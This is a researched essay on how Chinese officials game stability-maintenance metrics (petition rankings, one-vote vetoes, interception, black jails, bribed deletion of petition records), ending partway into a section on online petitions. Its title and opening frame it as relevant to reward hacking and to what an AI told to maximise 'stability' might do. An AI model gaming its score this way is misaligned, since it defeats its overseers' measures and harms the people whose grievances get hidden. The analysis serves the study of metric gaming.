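# How China's stability-maintenance metrics are gamed, and how AI security systems might game them

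## How Chinese officials are scored on stability, and what it means to game a score

Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is the Chinese party-state's work of preventing and containing protest, petitioning and dissent. Local officials do most of it, and the Chinese Communist Party judges how well they do it through cadre evaluation ("cadre" is the Party's word for an official). Higher levels set targets for the officials below them and score the results every year, and the scores affect pay, promotion and discipline. Many of the stability targets are simple counts, such as how many people joined a demonstration or took a petition to a higher level of government. A petition is a complaint that a citizen lodges with a government letters-and-visits office.

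The number of petitions can fall for reasons unrelated to whether people are content. Local officials have kidnapped or locked up people on their way to complain in Beijing, which lowers the count without resolving the dispute. Management scholars have long studied this kind of gaming in schools, banks and police forces. Computer scientists now study it in artificial intelligence, because engineers also train and grade AI systems by numerical scores. China's experience is therefore also relevant to what a capable AI might do if a government told it to maximise "stability".

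### The chain of command and its contracts

China's formal state has four levels below the leadership in Beijing: 31 provinces and their equivalents, then prefectures, counties and, at the bottom, townships. The Party committee at each level appoints, promotes, transfers and dismisses the senior officials one level down, so a township leader's career, for example, depends on the county. Each level also passes targets down to the next.

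Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, described the lowest link, between county and township. She spent seven months between 1996 and 1999 in twelve counties of Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang, and conducted about 150 interviews with local officials and entrepreneurs. These are rich coastal provinces, and target lists varied by place and year, so her details are a sample from that period, not a guide to today's lists. In every area she visited, the township's two leading officials, its Party secretary and government head, signed performance contracts with the county. Each field, such as industry, tax collection, family planning or social order, had its own contract, and the signatory was personally responsible for the figures. The head of one Shandong township pledged an industrial output of 700 million yuan and profits of 54 million. A Party secretary elsewhere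 signed a 20-page contract on social order.

Officials could trade off soft targets against other goals, but they had to meet hard targets, which were mostly economic. A few priority targets ranked above both and carried a one-vote veto (*yipiao foujue*), a rule under which failure on one target cancels good results on all the others. Family planning and social order were the two targets with this status nationwide. Counties could add their own, and one in Zhejiang that was short of land applied the veto to its cremation target.

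Counties also decided for themselves what counted as a failure of social order. In another Zhejiang county, the veto applied if there was an embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that killed someone, or a demonstration of more than 50 people. A township there could lead the county in harvests, tax revenue and factory growth and still fail its evaluation for the year because of one such demonstration.

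The formal grades look lenient. One county that Edin visited assessed 357 officials and found only two incompetent. But counties also ranked their townships against each other, and the ranking affected officials' bonuses and reputations. In one Jiangsu county in 1995, the leaders of the top township received bonuses of 8,580 yuan, while ordinary cadres in a middling township got 4,600. One county publicly praised the top 15 per cent of its cadres at the annual meeting and disgraced the bottom 5 per cent. Failing a veto target also barred the responsible official from the title of "advanced leader", a title that improved the chances of promotion. According to Edin, hard targets mattered for bonuses and political rewards, while priority targets formed the basis of personnel decisions.

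Stability became a higher priority in the early 1990s, according to Yuhua Wang and Carl Minzner's *The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (2015), as the leadership responded to the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. It raised the rank of police chiefs within the Party and rewrote evaluation standards to make local leaders more sensitive to protest. Some places added petition counts later, and one Zhejiang county began scoring its officials on them only in 1999.

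### Minzner's argument about cover-ups

Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, told a Washington roundtable in December 2009 that Chinese leaders use petitions to learn what is going on and do not expect the system to resolve every complaint. If 400 petitioners arrive from Sichuan in six months and few from Gansu, perhaps Sichuan has the worse officials. His remarks appear in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010). Edin also cites a study in which 80 per cent of the leads on official misconduct came from letters of complaint.

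But the same petition counts against the official it concerns. Edin found that in one Shandong county, problems with complaint letters counted as a breach of social order and so triggered the veto. According to Minzner, local officials in Anhui province received a warning if a group of 20 or more went to petition in Beijing, and a suspension if the group reached 30. For trips to the provincial capital, the thresholds were 50 and 100.

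In *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009), an article whose argument he condensed for the roundtable, Minzner argues that local leaders face no serious elections or independent courts. The main check on them is the targets set from above, which penalise the visible expression of a grievance. An official who faces suspension if a group of thirty reaches Beijing has a much stronger reason to stop them from getting there than to give them their land back. He also has the means to stop them. In a newspaper article that China Digital Times excerpted, Minzner pointed out that local Party secretaries control the local media, legislature and courts, and can stop information from reaching the capital.

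Citizens also learn from the thresholds. One Chinese scholar estimates that officials address fewer than 0.2 per cent of individual petitions. Crowds do better. In 2006, seventy migrant workers from Yingzhou, in Anhui, surrounded the provincial Party headquarters after the provincial high court rejected their claim for back wages. The next day provincial leaders arranged compensation, on terms that technically violated the court's decision. Minzner regards such successes as rare, but petitioners learn from them that numbers and disruption work where legal argument fails, and officials respond with more force. Minzner uses the word "counterproductive" in his article's subtitle because a rule meant to reduce unrest gives petitioners a reason to stage it and officials a reason to hide it.

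Edin studied much the same system and judged it favourably. She argues that China's central state had become better at controlling its local agents, and that policy failures owed more to conflicting priorities at the centre than to disobedience below. *Top-Down Accountability, Social Unrest, and Anticorruption in China* similarly argues that local officials tend to act against corruption when their superiors make it a primary target. These findings are easier to reconcile with Minzner's than they seem, because the harm he describes depends on local officials responding strongly to whatever the contract names. His evidence consists of written rules and individual cases, so it doesn't show how often officials bury a dispute and how often they settle it.

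### Proxies, Goodhart's law and gaming

A county can't measure stability directly, so it has to score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The number of petitioners, for example, can be quite a good proxy as long as no rewards or penalties depend on it, since places with many angry residents presumably do send more petitioners. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. This became Goodhart's law, which most people know in a later, shorter wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

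One way the collapse happens is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure while failing its purpose. People did this long before computers existed. *Performance Measures Games and Unintended Consequences*, from ICMA, an association of city and county managers, mentions Wells Fargo bank staff and schoolteachers, who can show better results on paper while customers and students go without what they need. When an AI system games the signal its developers use to train or score it, this is usually called reward hacking.

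*Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System* (Gao 2015) distinguishes benign gaming from pernicious gaming, in which officials sacrifice the public interest to meet a target. Suppose a township settles a dispute in January and backdates the paperwork to December. This games the annual count but harms hardly anyone. If the township instead locks up the complainant until January to protect its count, it harms the complainant. Gao attributes pernicious gaming to the combination of results-based targets imposed from above and very strong rewards for meeting them. She adds that officials often know the harm they are doing, but the way the system runs practically compels them to misreport anyway. If she is right, better morals among local officials would do little to reduce pernicious gaming.

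The definition is hard to apply when a target's purpose is unclear. A county that drags petitioners home is certainly gaming its petition target if Beijing wanted grievances settled, but perhaps Beijing wanted quiet. Cai and Chen, who study Chinese protest, argue that a central government that puts social control first, as it has under Xi Jinping, signals to local governments that it will tolerate coercion. On that reading, much rough local policing is obedience. Falsifying petition counts is still gaming even if Beijing tolerates coercion, because leaders who use petitions to find out which provinces are badly run gain nothing from a false count.

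### A small model

A little algebra shows why an official with no particular taste for deceit might end up practising it. Write his score as

M = s + d

where s is true stability, here the number of petitions that never happen because he settled the dispute behind them, and d is distortion, the number that disappear from the count in any other way. His superiors see only M. Effort on s costs him something, effort on d costs him something, and he buys whichever is cheaper.

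Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 60 live disputes, each of which will put one petitioner on a train to Beijing this year, and its contract allows 20. The Party secretary therefore needs M = 40. Settling a typical dispute costs 50,000 yuan in compensation and trouble, and stopping a petitioner at the station costs 10,000. Forty typical settlements would cost 2 million yuan, and forty stops would cost 400,000. But ten of the disputes are small wage claims that he can settle for 5,000 each, which is cheaper than a stop. He settles those ten and stops thirty other people, so s = 10 and d = 30, and he spends 350,000. The county reports M = 40, the same figure it would have reported if he had settled forty disputes.

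If exceeding the ceiling costs the county only a 300,000-yuan bonus, the secretary will miss the target, because meeting it costs 350,000 yuan. If the ceiling is a veto target, so that exceeding it wipes out a year's work worth 3 million yuan, he will spend the 350,000. Ten families then get their wages, but thirty people are also seized at a railway station, because the veto raises the amount he will spend without changing the relative cost of paying wages and having people seized.

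Inspection raises the cost of a stop. If his superiors discover one stop in twenty and fine him 200,000 yuan each time, a stop costs him 20,000 yuan on average, still well under the 50,000 for a typical settlement. They would have to discover one in five for the two to cost the same. Real inspectors have trouble getting near that rate. Edin notes that the monitoring bureaus' local offices are led by the same local governments they are supposed to check. The prefecture may not want to look either, since a county's bad numbers can become part of the prefecture's. In *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, Zhou (2009) treats collusion between local governments and their immediate superiors as an ordinary part of how the Chinese bureaucracy works.

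The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that settling costs more than stopping. This is plausible for land seizures, where compensation can be large, and Cai and Chen observe in general that concessions require resources. It is false for the ten wage claims, where the target had the effect its designers would have wanted. The model also treats each year as separate. In reality, the thirty disputes would remain the next year and the people involved would be angrier, which is the escalation that worries Minzner.

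The underlying theory comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 analysed an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so an employer may do better with weak rewards or a flat salary. A one-vote veto does nearly the opposite, because it attaches a very strong penalty to failure on a measured task.

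A superior's judgement of an official's work as a whole could replace the counts, but it is also a proxy. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports a large randomised experiment on this kind of evaluation among Chinese local civil servants. They tried to influence the particular person who would evaluate them, partly by shifting their effort towards the most important and most visible tasks.

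### Five ways to move a count

In the model, d covers every kind of distortion. In practice, an official who needs a different number has five ways to get one, and they leave different traces.

1. Solve the problem. The county pays the back wages and nobody has a reason to travel.
2. Suppress the signal. The grievance remains, but the event that would have registered it never takes place. Interception belongs here: officials stop petitioners on the way to a higher authority, or seize them there and take them home.
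3. Edit the record. The petitioner gets to Beijing and registers, and afterwards somebody has the entry deleted, often for a bribe. This is registration cancellation.
4. Reclassify the event. It happened and it is on file, under a heading that does not count. In a county where more than 50 demonstrators trigger the veto, a crowd of sixty might go down as two gatherings of thirty.
5. Produce the countable thing. Where the score rewards a high number, an official can manufacture the items, for example by arresting people who have done nothing.

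Real conduct does not always fit under just one of these. Minzner told the roundtable that some courts in southern China pay petitioners from the courts' own budgets to get them off the streets, without deciding their cases. This partly solves the problem, because the petitioner gets some money and may well go home satisfied. But it also buys the petitioner's silence and encourages other litigants to protest.

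### Counts that should fall and counts that should rise

Nearly all the stability targets in the contracts above are fewer-is-better metrics, which reward low counts of petitions, demonstrators and violent deaths. Arrest quotas and growth targets are more-is-better metrics, which reward high counts. The hypothesis is that officials game the two kinds differently. To get a count below its true level, an official has to hide something real, so fewer-is-better metrics should encourage hiding. More-is-better metrics should encourage invention, because getting a count above its true level requires making something up.

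Put this simply, the point is close to arithmetic. The empirical question is whether officials under pressure take these routes instead of doing honest work, and on what scale. There is some evidence that they do so with growth figures. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that Chinese cities increasingly exaggerate their economic performance over a leader's first term, peaking in its final year. It also finds that rivals push each other to exaggerate, and that exaggeration improves the odds of promotion.

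The distinction matters most because hiding and invention hurt different people. An official who hides a problem leaves an existing victim without a remedy and his own superiors without a warning. If officials invent a threat instead, they create a new victim by wrongly flagging someone as dangerous, which is a false positive.

Some measures are both kinds at once. Police forces often judge themselves by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solve. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* warns that officers under strong incentives may misreport both crimes and clearances. An officer can raise the rate by blaming the wrong person for a burglary or by never recording the burglary.

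The hypothesis could also be wrong. Evidence against it would include officials inventing threats when they had to keep a number low, or concealing real ones when they had a quota to fill. A rival explanation is that the direction of the metric matters less than who records it, and that officials falsify whatever they record themselves, upwards or downwards as required. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which someone else does the counting.

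## The petition rankings of 2004 to 2013

From late 2004 until early 2013, China's central authorities ranked the provinces by the number of petitioners who reached Beijing. Because offices in the capital recorded the petitioners, a county official who wanted a lower number could not make one up himself. He had to keep petitioners away from those offices or bribe the staff inside. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien 2012) describes how local officials came to do both, based on internal documents and interviews with thirty petitioners, three Beijing police officers and three local officials.

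### The surge of 2003

A petitioner in Beijing had to start at the State Bureau for Letters and Visits, the national petition office. Staff gave out a limited number of forms each day, so people typically waited several days for one. After a short interview, the petitioner received a referral, usually back to a local government office. Petition offices often passed these referrals to the officials the petitioner had accused, some of whom retaliated.

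Even so, registrations between late June and the end of September 2003 were nearly 60 per cent higher than a year earlier. They rose another 58 per cent in 2004 and did not fall until the last quarter of 2006. Police officials estimated that for much of this period about a quarter of a million people were seeking hearings in Beijing.

Zhou Zhanshun, who ran the State Bureau until 2005, had warned in 1999 that the injustices of two decades of market reform would bring more people to Beijing. Li and colleagues accept that the grievances were real, but they see no sign that these got much worse just before 2003. But the leadership had changed. Hu Jintao became Party leader in November 2002 and Wen Jiabao became premier in March 2003, and both presented themselves as friends of the people whom reform had left behind. In June 2003 they abolished custody and repatriation, under which police could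 detain rural people who lacked city papers and send them home. Guards at one of its centres had beaten a young migrant worker, Sun Zhigang, to death. Petitioners could now stay in Beijing with less fear, and one veteran told the researchers that many people had been watching and waiting for such a change.

If this explanation is right, the petition count rose when people became more hopeful about petitioning, as well as when they had more grievances. A county with the same number of wronged residents in 2004 as in 2002 would have had more petitioners in Beijing, which would have made its officials look worse. So the count was an unreliable measure of stability even before anyone began to game it.

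### Majialou and the monthly circulars

The new leaders were fairly tolerant at first, probably because the crowds made their predecessors look bad. In early 2004 the central government asked the city to subsidise free buses from the railway station near the petitioners' settlement to the ministries. But a referral rarely solved anything, and some petitioners turned to what officials call non-normal petitioning, outside the prescribed places and procedures. They scattered leaflets in front of Mao's portrait at Tiananmen Square, climbed the lamp posts there, or ran at the gates of the leadership compound as if to break in.

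In September 2004 the authorities opened a holding centre for these people at Majialou, in suburban Beijing. It had three large walled courtyards with offices, canteens and bare sleeping quarters. Petitioners arrived by bus. Staff photographed them, had them fill in a form admitting to non-normal petitioning, and told their home governments to fetch them. The cadre who collected a petitioner had to sign a contract promising that the person would stop.

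Some local cadres didn't come at all. Others released the petitioner as soon as they had left the centre, or handed the signed contract to the petitioner it concerned. This changed in late 2004, when a central committee on petitioning began issuing monthly circulars that ranked every province by the number of non-normal cases registered at Majialou. A bad rank did little immediate harm to a provincial leader's evaluation in his current post, but it could hurt his chances of promotion. Nearly every province then ranked its own prefectures by their registered petitions in Beijing, and the pressure passed down to the counties.

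The pressure often grew as it passed down to lower levels of government. In Henan, one prefecture's Party secretary wanted a seat on the provincial standing committee and reportedly feared that rivals would use his prefecture's petition ranking against him. A county official under him announced that the old approach, "loud thunder with few rain drops", was over. Until then, the county had used circulars and written self-criticisms to punish officials who broke their petition contracts.

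Under a fixed ceiling like those in the township contracts, a county allowed 20 petitioners can relax at 19. But in a ranking somebody is always worst, so a county that halves its number will still look bad if its neighbours cut theirs by more. The circulars also took no account of distance from Beijing, which county secretaries can't change. *The Machinery of Stability Preservation*, an investigation by Xu and Li (2011) for the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, reports that Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, sent 15,700 petitions to the capital in 2009, while the more populous Henan sent 5,700. Those totals are for petitions in general, but cheap travel presumably raises the non-normal count too.

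### The hard target of 2006

The State Council's *Regulations on Letters and Visits* took effect in May 2005. They limited a group of petitioners to five representatives and assigned each case to the petitioner's home area, even when the complaint was about officials there. In 2006, central directives made controlling non-normal petitioning in Beijing a hard target. The penalties for missing it ranged from a smaller bonus or criticism by name to dismissal, expulsion from the Party and prosecution. Some places added a one-vote veto for county leaders.

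Many counties passed the risk on to individual cadres. They "contracted" each troublesome petitioner to a named cadre, who had to bring the person back from Beijing, prevent another trip and, at least on paper, solve the person's problem according to law.

Sources conflict on how much one petitioner could hurt an official. Dui Hua, a human rights organisation in San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that a single resident registering a complaint in Beijing could have serious consequences for an official's career. Li and colleagues have no evidence that anyone failed an appraisal over a single petitioner. The punishments they documented were milder. In Hebei, for instance, a provincial committee reprimanded six county officials by name for not travelling to the provincial capital to report on their assigned petitioners.

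The two claims are partly compatible, since an official can pass his appraisal and still lose a promotion. The lack of failures is only weak evidence that the threat was empty, because if officials were frightened enough to intercept or delete nearly every case, their superiors would have had few left to punish. But Dui Hua names no official whose career ended this way, so the claim about a single petitioner remains unproven. The fear is well documented. A Party secretary in Hebei told the researchers he could accept that 80 per cent of petitioners were reasonable, but that for the other 20 per cent Beijing had given him a hard target with a veto attached and no policy for meeting it.

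### Settling and stalling

Some officials did settle disputes. They often threatened the petitioner first and then offered modest compensation, which they called poverty relief, on condition that the petitioning stopped for good. One county Party secretary in Hebei called in a group of farmers who had petitioned in Beijing about embezzled funds. He had the village's Party secretary read out a resignation letter and then sit in silence while the farmers berated him.

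Dealing with a dispute early can be very cheap. Xu and Li visited Yun'an, a farming county in Guangdong, which pays a village office 50 to 100 yuan for each incident it handles successfully and a town office 200 to 300. The whole scheme cost about 20,000 yuan in 2010. The county's deputy Party secretary said that a single petition case in Beijing costs at least that much. (What counts as "handled" is up to the county, of course.)

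More often, officials stalled. Sometimes they had no power to do anything else. A Hunan businessman accused authorities in Henan of a fraud that had bankrupted him, but his case had to be registered under Hunan, which could not give orders to Henan. Other complaints were decades old, and the evidence was gone. Some demands were impossible to meet. A Henan woman whose neighbour's new house blocked her sunlight turned down his offer of compensation and asked the government to buy her a house instead.

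Many of the negotiations that did begin failed because of distrust. Petitioners took an offer as a sign that they could get more, and officials withdrew offers that petitioners seemed too ready to accept. Li and colleagues give most weight to bureaucratic politics. Settling a case can expose an official's colleagues or predecessors. A police chief in Guizhou told a farmer whose son had died after a beating in custody that he could not possibly win, because a full train carriage of officials would have to lose their jobs if he did.

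*Managing Social Stability* (2016) comes to a similar conclusion using memos from one township government's meetings between 2001 and 2007. Officials there worked to contain discontent but did little to resolve it, partly, the study finds, because the evaluation system led them to think in the short term and avoid penalties. County leaders whom Li and colleagues interviewed also thought in the short term, since they expected to have moved to another post by the time repression caused serious trouble.

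### Interception and black jails

After the 2006 directives, stalling became dangerous, and most local governments turned to force. At politically sensitive times, some set up three lines of defence. Police watched the petitioner's home around the clock, officers checked passengers at railway and long-distance bus stations if the petitioner slipped out, and the county's liaison office in Beijing searched for anyone who got past them. Retrievers, as petitioners call the men who do this work, waited near the State Bureau, sometimes dressed as petitioners, and picked out their own people by accent. Retrievers from different provinces paid each other to carry out beatings, so that petitioners wouldn't recognise their attackers. When asked whether any of this was legal, a retriever from Henan compared it to enforcing birth control, another hard target, and said that nobody cared about the law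 there either.

Many of the people they caught went to black jails, secret and unlawful lock-ups in hostels, nursing homes and the basements of liaison offices. Human Rights Watch's *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) draws on interviews with 38 former detainees, all petitioners. Guards had beaten many of them and kept them short of food, sleep and medical care. One detainee, a fifteen-year-old girl who had come to Beijing to petition for her disabled father, was locked in a nursing home in Gansu for more than two months. A Chinese legal expert estimated that there were up to 10,000 such detentions a year in Beijing, including repeat detentions. Estimates of the number of black jails ranged from 7 to 50. The Chinese government told the United Nations in June 2009 that the country had none, but in February 2013 ten people went to prison for illegally detaining petitioners from Henan.

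Local governments sent petitioners who kept coming back to "legal education schools", labour camps, drug rehabilitation centres and mental hospitals. Some counties wrote the practice into their scoring. Human Rights Watch cites a 2007 directive from Shimen County, in Hunan, which added two points to an official's evaluation if petitioners who had gone to Beijing or the provincial capital were promptly returned to the county and put in "law learning classes", and deducted half a point if they were not. Taken alone, this clause rewards officials only if someone has travelled, so more trips can earn more points in a system meant to reward fewer. Another clause may well have deducted points for the trip itself.

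Retrievers were already working in Beijing in the late 1990s, before the rankings began. Human Rights Watch dates the first black jails to within months of the end of custody and repatriation in June 2003, so they probably predate the first monthly circular. Local governments had used custody and repatriation to remove petitioners legally, and they began to replace it with these illegal jails. The rankings and the hard target then gave every county a reason to use them.

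### Registration cancellation

If a petitioner managed to register, officials' last resort was to have the registration cancelled before it became a permanent record. They bribed staff at the State Bureau and at Majialou to delete names from their computers. Richer areas rented offices in the State Bureau's building and paid receptionists to send petitioners there. Others bribed Beijing police to take detained petitioners straight to the county's liaison office, so that Majialou never recorded the case. Police officers told Li and colleagues that the price ranged from 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner.

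Local leaders discussed this openly among themselves. Xu and Li quote a March 2007 speech in which the head of law and order in Song County, Henan, told a meeting that from then on they must pay whenever anyone petitioned, because paying was only an economic expense, while failing to pay would damage their political futures. Li and colleagues quote two county officials from Henan making almost the same comparison between a financial loss and a political one.

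Prosecutors later charged Xu Jie, who had become deputy head of the State Bureau in 2005, with taking bribes between 2006 and 2013 for favours that included altering petition data, according to An Ran's report on the indictment for the news site Huanqiu. The Party had announced an investigation of him in November 2013, as Zhao (2013) reported in *Petition-handling official in hot water for violations* for *China Daily*. Other defendants in the same group of cases included a former division head and staff on temporary postings. A court sentenced Xu to 13 years in prison in 2015 for taking about 5.5 million yuan in bribes, according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *Corruption at top rung of China's ancient petition system*.

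Bureau staff used methods besides deletion, according to a passage from the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily* quoted in HKU's *State Bureau for Letters and Calls*. They talked visitors out of petitioning and left visits unreported. They also reclassified cases by changing the area to which a problem belonged and entering group visits as individual ones.

This bribery counts against the idea that officials falsify only what they record themselves. The central government had its own staff count the petitions, 700 kilometres or more from places like Song County, and local officials bribed them. Using central staff raised the price of a false count to somewhere between 2,000 and 40,000 yuan, which frightened county officials could afford. The bribery also suggests that the threat of punishment weakened the safeguard, since the more an official stood to lose from an entry, the more he would pay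 a clerk to delete it.

### The Jilin refund

In one case from Jilin province, a man asked a city government to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance based on misleading information. The city conceded that his request was not unreasonable and that the sum was fairly small, but it refused because tens of thousands of other retired workers had been required to buy the same insurance and might also ask for refunds.

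Paying the refund could have cost the city far more than repeatedly deleting the son's registration, because other workers might have claimed refunds too. Deleting one registration in Beijing could cost as much as 40,000 yuan, twice the refund. But if the refund brought in 10,000 more claims, the low end of "tens of thousands", the city would owe about 200 million yuan, enough to delete the son's registration 5,000 times, or once a week for 96 years. If only one in a hundred of those workers heard about the refund and claimed, the city would still owe about 2 million yuan, enough for 50 deletions. Li and colleagues don't report that this city paid for any deletions, and the two prices come from different places, so the calculation is only an illustration.

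The cost of settling a dispute therefore depends on how many other people have the same one. Ten people with unrelated wage claims may all get paid, but ten thousand people with the same claim are likely to get nothing, because paying one of them would concede the claim to the rest. Gaming will then remove complaints about widespread wrongs in particular, though a government that uses petitions to find bad policies would presumably want to hear about those first.

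A deletion sets no precedent because nobody outside the office knows about it. Calling compensation "poverty relief" may also have helped avoid a precedent, since a county can give one family relief without conceding that it owes the neighbours anything.

### What the falling count proves

In late 2006 the State Bureau recorded the first fall in registered petitions since its founding in 2000. This alone proves very little, because local officials were paying to edit the register at the time. In the first three months of 2007, for example, Song County residents made 25 trips to Beijing, involving 65 people, but the national register showed only one of those trips. The other 24 were missing, whether because officials intercepted the petitioners or had registrations deleted, or because petitioners gave up on the queue. The county's own internal record was apparently accurate.

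Song County may have been exceptional, and bribery like that in Xu Jie's case could hardly explain the whole national decline. At the police officers' prices, 5.5 million yuan would buy about 140 to 2,750 deletions over seven years, and some of that money paid for other favours. The State Bureau received 586,400 letters and visits in 2000. But Xu was only one of several people taking money, and the rankings counted non-normal cases, which were far fewer. A few hundred deletions could change a province's rank with little effect on the total.

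One estimate does not depend on the register. Long-time petitioners and Beijing police officers judged that the number of petitioners living in the capital fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008. The police had an interest in reporting success, but the petitioners had no obvious reason to help them, so their agreement makes a real fall likely. The size of the fall is less certain, because the city demolished the petitioners' main settlement in 2007 and its residents scattered to suburbs where nobody could easily count them. The comparison also starts in the middle of the surge and ends in the year of the Beijing Olympics, before which every county Party secretary had orders to deal personally with petitioners who had been to the capital.

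Even if petitioning really fell by two-thirds, that would not mean two-thirds of the disputes were over. Petitioning had surged without a matching rise in injustice, and it could fall without a matching decline, as people lost hope in the new leaders or learned what retrievers did. Li and colleagues conclude that repression and sabotage largely worked, in the sense that petitioners no longer seriously threatened order in the capital. If order in the capital was all that Beijing wanted, the hard target succeeded, but it also led to widespread violence and corrupted the petition office. The new figures were also a worse source of information about local abuses than the old ones.

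### The stability business

The rankings also let people earn money from instability, most simply by threatening to go to Beijing. In *The Power of Instability* (2013), the sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang found that grassroots officials in China handle much unrest by bargaining with protesters and paying them cash to stay quiet. They call this protest bargaining and argue that it takes the politics out of a dispute, because both sides come to treat it as a negotiation over price.

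The case of Xu Xueling, from the town of Quangou in Shandong, shows how hard it can be to say who is exploiting whom. Hong Kong Free Press' *Shandong petitioner sentenced to 4 years in prison for taking money* (2016) reports that she began petitioning about ten years earlier because someone had beaten her sister. In 2008 local authorities had her diagnosed with "hysteria" and put her in a psychiatric hospital. Her sister's case was then settled through negotiation, but Xu now had her own complaint about the hospital and petitioned over that. The authorities committed her again in 2009.

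Town staff also paid her. She testified that one of them gave her 10,000 yuan in cash to stay at home and look after her health, and others gave her money as loans. Supervisors approved some of the payments in advance. Courts later found that she had extracted 37,700 yuan by threatening to petition in Beijing, and sentenced her to four years for "provocation and causing a disturbance". Her lawyer argued that the town had been free to refuse to pay. An evaluation after her arrest in 2015 found no sign of mental illness.

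Her threat was worth money only because a trip to Beijing would hurt someone in the town government more than paying her would. This gave petitioners a reason to keep disputes alive, and some with weak or invented grievances evidently noticed. A metric that rewards low numbers would be expected to make officials hide trouble, but here it led other people to create some. A former county Party secretary told Li and colleagues about a soldier who had injured his legs falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower room. The soldier claimed to have been on duty and threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money. The story comes from the side that was paying, but the incentive it describes is real.

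Contractors had a similar interest. Anyuanding, a Beijing security company, once held interception contracts with departments of 19 provincial-level governments. Security firms charged 200 to 400 yuan for each person they "controlled", the same again for restraining them, and extra for transport. The county wanted no petitioners in Beijing, because its metric rewarded having fewer, but a firm paid on these terms would have earned more when more came and nothing if none did.

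Central policy pushed work towards such firms. The government closed 625 local liaison offices in Beijing because they had become hard to manage, which made it more expensive for counties to station their own people there. One basic-level court had been sending all its young male judges to Beijing in turn, mainly to intercept petitioners at the Supreme People's Court. Xu and Li describe an unlicensed 19-seat bus that left Beijing for Changsha in March 2011, carrying eleven petitioners, three Changsha officials and fourteen security guards. After 17 hours it ran into the back of a truck, seriously injuring eight people. One of the petitioners, Liu Hua, made his own way home, where local officials took him to the Carefree Mountain Villa and kept him there until the annual session of parliament was over.

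Xu and Li argue that liaison offices, security firms and petition officials all wanted this market to grow, and that people began to label unrelated things as stability work to collect money for them. They don't describe a firm that stirred up petitions to create business, so there is better evidence that the incentive existed than that firms acted on it.

### The suspension, and Hefei

After the new leadership under Xi Jinping took office in March 2013, the central government ordered the State Bureau to stop compiling its monthly national rankings, according to a mainland newspaper report cited in the South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted*. The year before, the case of Tang Hui had caused public anger. Tang, a mother from Hunan, had petitioned for harsher sentences for the men who raped her eleven-year-old daughter and forced her into prostitution.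 In August 2012 the city of Yongzhou gave Tang 18 months in a labour camp but released her after eight days of media pressure. Yongzhou had warned its counties and villages that complaints reaching the city or Beijing would lower their scores, according to SHINE's *Make your plea*. After the rankings stopped, a petition official in a western province told reporters that he could concentrate on handling complaints and stop worrying about the figures.

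There were reasons to doubt him. Yao Wenhui, a newspaper columnist whose article Dui Hua translated, pointed out that most petitions accuse local officials of something, so those officials would want to block them even without a ranking. Ying Xing, a sociologist whom Xu and Li cite, argues that Beijing keeps the petition system so that citizens can report on local governments, but also tells those governments to keep conflicts from reaching Beijing. Ending the ranking did not resolve this contradiction. In 2017 the South China Morning Post's *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities* reported that petitioners who reached the capital, especially during important political events, still badly hurt local officials' appraisals.

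Not every local government followed Beijing's lead. In May 2013 the Party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, proposed a new monthly ranking of the city's counties and districts, to begin on 1 June. It would count non-normal petitions and mass petitions to the provincial capital. He said he wanted officials to resolve problems at the grassroots, which was also the original justification for the national table. Leaders of the two worst areas each month would be called in for "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. Those in the worst two for two months running would have to meet the Party secretary, and officials who came worst three months in a row could lose their posts. Since Hefei is itself the provincial capital, a group from one of its districts could worsen that district's ranking by petitioning without leaving the city.

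## Online petitions and Zhengzhou's health codes

In 2014, the year after the national rankings stopped, the central government told petition offices to build an online system for receiving, handling and publishing complaints, partly so the public could check what officials did with them. Someone who files online can follow each step of the case on a phone, and would notice if a bribed clerk deleted it.

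*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studies the results in one district of a very large Chinese city. F District, as the paper calls it, has about 1.12 million residents and many disputes over construction and property management. The researchers sorted 861 complaints the district published between 2022 and 2024, read internal documents on how superiors assess petition officials, and interviewed 28 of those officials, 22 petitioners, eight court and judicial staff and six experts.

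### How officials handle an online petition

Residents can complain through the government website, a phone app or the petition office's account on the messaging service WeChat. F District also runs "delivery-style" petitions, modelled on food delivery. A resident scans a QR code and describes the problem in text, speech or pictures. Software sorts the dispute by type and forwards it. Petition staff check it and pass it to the department or neighbourhood responsible. Officials must reply within seven days or face discipline. The resident can then rate the officials, and the ratings count in their annual appraisals. Online filings rose from 32.4 per cent of the district's petitions in 2019 to almost 70 per cent in 2023.

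Superiors also judge petition officials on how quickly they contact the petitioner and handle the case, how many online petitions they answer, and how many people file the same complaint again. Officials fail the assessment if they mishandle a case so badly that it causes a major mass incident (the official term for collective protests, strikes and riots).

The total number of complaints is not on this list. Under the old rankings, a petitioner's arrival in Beijing counted against the county whatever happened next. An online complaint mostly hurts officials if they answer it late, the person repeats it or the rating is bad, so officials have less reason to stop people from complaining online, but they still have a reason to keep petitioners away from Beijing. *Engagement without Resolution* (Huan He, 2025) found that the number of non-normal petitions reaching higher levels was still a hard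 target for neighbourhood officials in another large city.

### Replies without solutions

F District completed 91 per cent of its cases in a year. A petition official told Hu and colleagues that completing a case usually means telling the petitioner the outcome, while resolving it means meeting the petitioner's demand. The 861 published complaints show a large gap between completion and resolution.

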